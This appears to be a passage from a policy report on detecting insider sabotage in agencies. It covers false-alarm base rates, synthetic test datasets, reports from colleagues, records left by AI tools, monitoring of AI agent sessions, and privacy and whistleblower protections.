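Real logs are sensitive, so many researchers test detectors on synthetic ones, most often Carnegie Mellon's CERT Insider Threat Dataset. Its creators generated ordinary activity by random sampling. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees behave far less predictably, so a detector tested on the dataset will probably raise more false alarms in practice than its published results suggest. They consider even the published false-alarm rates, often around 1%, too high to be usable at Google.

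Other researchers broadly agree. *Chimera* (2025) links unrealistic data to high false alarm rates and poor performance in new settings, and *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) adds that a detector trained on one company's staff rarely works directly at another. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) presents a newer artificial dataset of 2,904 records, about 96% of them irrelevant. Some AI models scored equally well at reaching the right verdict but differed so much in false alarms that only some of them were practical to use.

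Artificial data can help an agency discard weak products, but the agency needs a trial on its own logs to learn how many alerts its analysts would face. The trial needs volunteers or inserted test cases, as were used at Google and in PRODIGAL.

### Why most alerts are wrong

False alarms matter so much because of the base rate, which is how common something is in the population being watched. An agency might have 20,000 staff, two of them saboteurs, and a detector that catches 90% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but the proportion of saboteurs is close to that in Google's exercise.

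The detector flags 1.8 saboteurs on average (0.9 × 2) and about 200 honest people (0.01 × 19,998). Fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged is a saboteur. A manager who heard that the detector was "99% accurate" might assume that a flagged person was almost certainly guilty.

Suppose the agency acts only when a second, weaker signal also flags the same person. This signal also catches 90% of saboteurs but wrongly flags 5% of honest staff. If the two signals err independently, about ten honest people would still be flagged, and the share of correct alerts would rise to about 14%.

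| Rule for raising an alert | Saboteurs flagged | Honest staff flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| Both signals, independent errors | 1.6 | 10 | 14% |
| Both signals, related errors | 1.6 | 60 | 2.6% |

The last row shows the result if the second signal wrongly flags 30% of the people the first wrongly flagged. This could easily happen if both signals came from computer logs, since someone who works odd hours on an unusual project will look strange in several logs at once. Requiring both signals also means that the agency misses 19% of saboteurs instead of 10%.

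Monitoring fewer people also reduces false alarms. If both saboteurs are among 500 staff with privileged access and the agency monitors only those 500, the first signal alone wrongly flags about five people, and about 27% of its alerts are correct. The agency would miss a saboteur outside that group, but such a person could do less harm.

### Reports from colleagues and managers

A second signal is most useful when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. A log shows that someone opened an unfamiliar database, but not that they have been threatening to "make this place pay". A colleague may know about the threat without knowing about the database. In the 2005 study, most saboteurs had worried someone beforehand. Colleagues also found both Makwana's and Duchak's code.

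Gardner and colleagues treat anonymous reports from staff as a source of data alongside technical logs. They describe an insider who set off several warnings before planting a logic bomb on an important server. The organisation thought each warning was too minor to investigate, and nobody connected them. They also say that malicious insiders often act within 90 days of their departure. When someone resigns, the personnel office should tell the monitoring team, which then reviews that person's activity over the previous 90 days and watches what they do afterwards. Focusing on people who are leaving also eases the base-rate problem, because saboteurs are more common among them than among staff in general.

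The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives similar advice in its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide, which it revised in September 2026 for the first time since 2020. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the guide recommends that a group of physical security, personnel, IT, legal and privacy staff assess concerns together. It also recommends closer coordination when an employer dismisses someone. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* reports that CISA had already published separate guidance in January on building such teams.

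A colleague's report counts as a second signal only if it is independent of the first. If a security officer asks a manager whether an employee has "seemed strange lately", the manager will probably think of something. Investigators should look for concerns that people raised before the alert, or ask neutral questions.

Suspicion can also fall on the wrong people. *HBEE* (2026), a simulation of an office with AI characters, found that a system designed to flag whoever colleagues suspect most might disproportionately flag innocent people if the real culprit adapts. It also warns that illness, family trouble, a change of role or neurodivergence could look like a threat. A simulation cannot show how often these mistakes happen in real offices, but the paper sensibly recommends that an alert should prompt a person to investigate and should never trigger a penalty automatically.

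Human judgement takes time, however, and Muneeb Akhter needed only minutes. An alert can automatically pause a mass deletion while people decide what to do about the person who started it.

### Records that AI tools create

An insider who uses an AI tool may leave three further kinds of record. The first is the conversation, meaning the prompts and replies. If the tool is an agent, there may also be a log of its actions, including the files it read and the commands it ran. The third is the source code's version history, which links each change to a user but may not show which lines an AI wrote.

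Prompts can provide evidence of intent, which code and ordinary logs rarely do. A planted flaw looks much like a mistake, but a prompt asking for exactly that flaw shows that the developer intended it. Prompts could also clear an honest developer by showing that they asked for something harmless and the assistant introduced the error.

Who holds these records depends on where the tool runs and whose account it uses.

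| Tool | What the employer can usually see | What the provider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's account with a provider | Prompts and agent actions, if it chose to record them | Prompts and replies, for as long as the contract allows |
| Employee's personal account | At most, that someone used the service | Prompts and replies, but often not who the employer is |
| Downloaded model on a work computer | Whatever the computer's monitoring records | Nothing |
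| Downloaded model on a private computer | Nothing until the result reaches its systems | Nothing |

Investigators have used records of AI use as evidence. Prosecutors quoted Muneeb Akhter's questions about clearing logs, although it is unclear whether they got the questions from the AI provider or from a computer. In the VoidLink case, the evidence came from files the developer had left exposed. Neither case shows that an employer's records of AI use exposed a saboteur in time.

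How long the records last depends on the contract, the provider's policy and the law. Some business customers arrange for the provider to store no prompts, and public bodies with confidential data have good reason to ask for this. Customers with such an arrangement need to keep their own copy, or there may be none. However, a user who deletes a conversation cannot be sure it has gone. In 2025 the court in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

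Even well-kept records may be deleted too soon. In a 2021 memorandum, the White House told federal agencies to keep most security logs readily available for 12 months and in storage for another 18 months. Tipton's code was in Wisconsin's machines for about eight years before anyone found it. An agency that wants to investigate old sabotage should keep at least the records that link code to people for as long as the code is in use.

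### Watching AI sessions for misuse

An employer can also monitor AI sessions as they happen. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors employees' AI agents in a working company and sends suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts judged 34% of the alerts correct, 17% correct but harmless, and 49% false. The harmless alerts came mainly from the company's own security testers.

That is far better than the 1% in the invented example, largely because the system was detecting something much more common than sabotage. The most frequent correct alert concerned exposed credentials, such as passwords, and much of that is probably carelessness. The false alarms came largely from complicated sessions, such as analysing a large codebase. Programmers who maintain an old benefits system do this kind of work, so an agency might see even more false alarms.

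Providers also monitor their services. Automated systems flag conversations that seem to break the rules, and staff can investigate and close accounts. A provider sees patterns across many customers, which is presumably how Anthropic recognised the North Korean workers who depended on Claude. But it seldom knows what a particular employee is authorised to do, a gap that also limits refusals. Providers face a base-rate problem too. If a provider with 100 million users wrongly flagged one in 10,000 each month (invented figures), it would have 10,000 false alarms to review.

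When staff use personal accounts, the provider may see a worrying request without knowing which agency to warn, and the agency doesn't see the request. Banning personal accounts helps only if the approved tools are good enough that people use them. Even officials responsible for security sometimes use other tools. CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exemption, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

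Insiders can also run models privately, so an agency may have no records of their AI use. It should treat any records it does get as supplementary. Its main evidence has to come from its own systems, which an insider must eventually access to do any damage.

### Does AI blur the older warning signs?

When an employee suddenly did work beyond their usual skill, that used to be a reason to look more closely. Colleagues would have been surprised if a support contractor who had never programmed submitted a complex change. With an AI assistant, the same change may be an honest attempt to help, and managers may even have encouraged it. Researchers do not appear to have measured how much AI assistants weaken this signal, so what follows is inference.

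AI assistants probably make some signals in the logs less informative. An agent can read hundreds of files to answer one innocent question, so the volume of files opened under an employee's account is weaker evidence of the employee's intentions. A saboteur with an AI assistant may also need to ask colleagues fewer revealing questions. Facade's method does not transfer easily to agents because it describes people by their meetings, managers and code reviews, and Kantchelian and colleagues regard the monitoring of AI agents as an unsolved problem. If an agent acts through its user's account, its activity also distorts the baseline for that person's normal behavior.

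However, baselines can remain useful despite a good deal of change. A version of Facade trained on data that ended a year before the exercise detected attackers nearly as well as one trained on recent data, despite the reorganisations in between. But AI agents may change everyone's habits faster than reorganisations do, so an agency should probably retrain its detector after introducing agents.

If these technical signals weaken while signs of grievance stay as visible as before, reports from colleagues become relatively more valuable.

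CISA's new guidance gives agencies little help with this. Its AI section warns about insiders who tamper with AI models or expose data through unapproved tools, and about outsiders who use AI to deceive staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* points out that the new material does not assess AI's wider role in insider incidents.

### Privacy, whistleblowing and false accusation

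Monitoring affects thousands of honest people to find one or two dishonest ones. Prompts are especially revealing, because people ask AI tools about their health, debts and difficulties with a manager, sometimes on a work computer. Gardner and colleagues suggest that chat and email logs can give insight into employees' "concerning personality traits". Searching logs for such traits is hard to justify, because PRODIGAL's purpose-built saboteur detector drew on much more concrete behaviour and still sometimes did no better than chance.

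Employment and privacy laws limit how employers can monitor staff, and the limits vary by country. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a specific and legitimate purpose, must be open about the monitoring and may collect only the data that purpose requires. The security team cannot automatically use data that the personnel office collected for another reason. In the United States, the rules are spread across federal and state law, so Gardner and colleagues advise employers to consult lawyers before they start monitoring and to tell staff about it.

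Whistleblowing is the hardest case because it can look just like misconduct. Someone gathering proof of wrongdoing opens unusual files, copies documents and contacts outsiders. In 2012 it emerged that the US Food and Drug Administration had monitored the computers of scientists who had complained about its approval of medical devices. The software captured their messages to members of Congress and to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. The agency said it was investigating leaks of confidential information. The Office of Special Counsel then urged agencies to make sure their monitoring did not discourage people from reporting wrongdoing.

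Such discouragement also weakens security. An agency depends on staff to report worrying behaviour, and people who think management reads everything may decide to say nothing. Mika Aalto, who runs the security training company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that "fear-based monitoring" had failed to change behaviour. His company sells an alternative, but monitoring staff can still conflict with relying on them to report concerns.

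Supporters of monitoring can reply that it need not be so intrusive. Facade uses records of who opened which resource and ignores the contents. It excludes private meetings, personal accounts and general web browsing, and Google checks that certain groups of employees are not over-represented among the people it flags. PRODIGAL's researchers worked with anonymised users. An agency could also anonymise its users and reveal a name only when two authorised people agree that the case justifies it. It could seal stored prompts and open them only for a specific investigation, and it could exclude communications with inspectors general, lawyers and unions from monitoring.

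The monitoring team needs watching too, since its members can see sensitive data about everyone else. Someone outside the team should hold a log of every search it makes.

Fair procedure is the main protection against false accusation. In the hypothetical agency, even requiring two independent signals leaves ten honest people under suspicion for every one or two saboteurs. Everyone flagged should have a chance to explain before any penalty, and should be told what the concern is unless that would endanger an active investigation. If the explanation holds up, the agency should delete the alert from the person's record so that it does not count against them the next time the software flags them.
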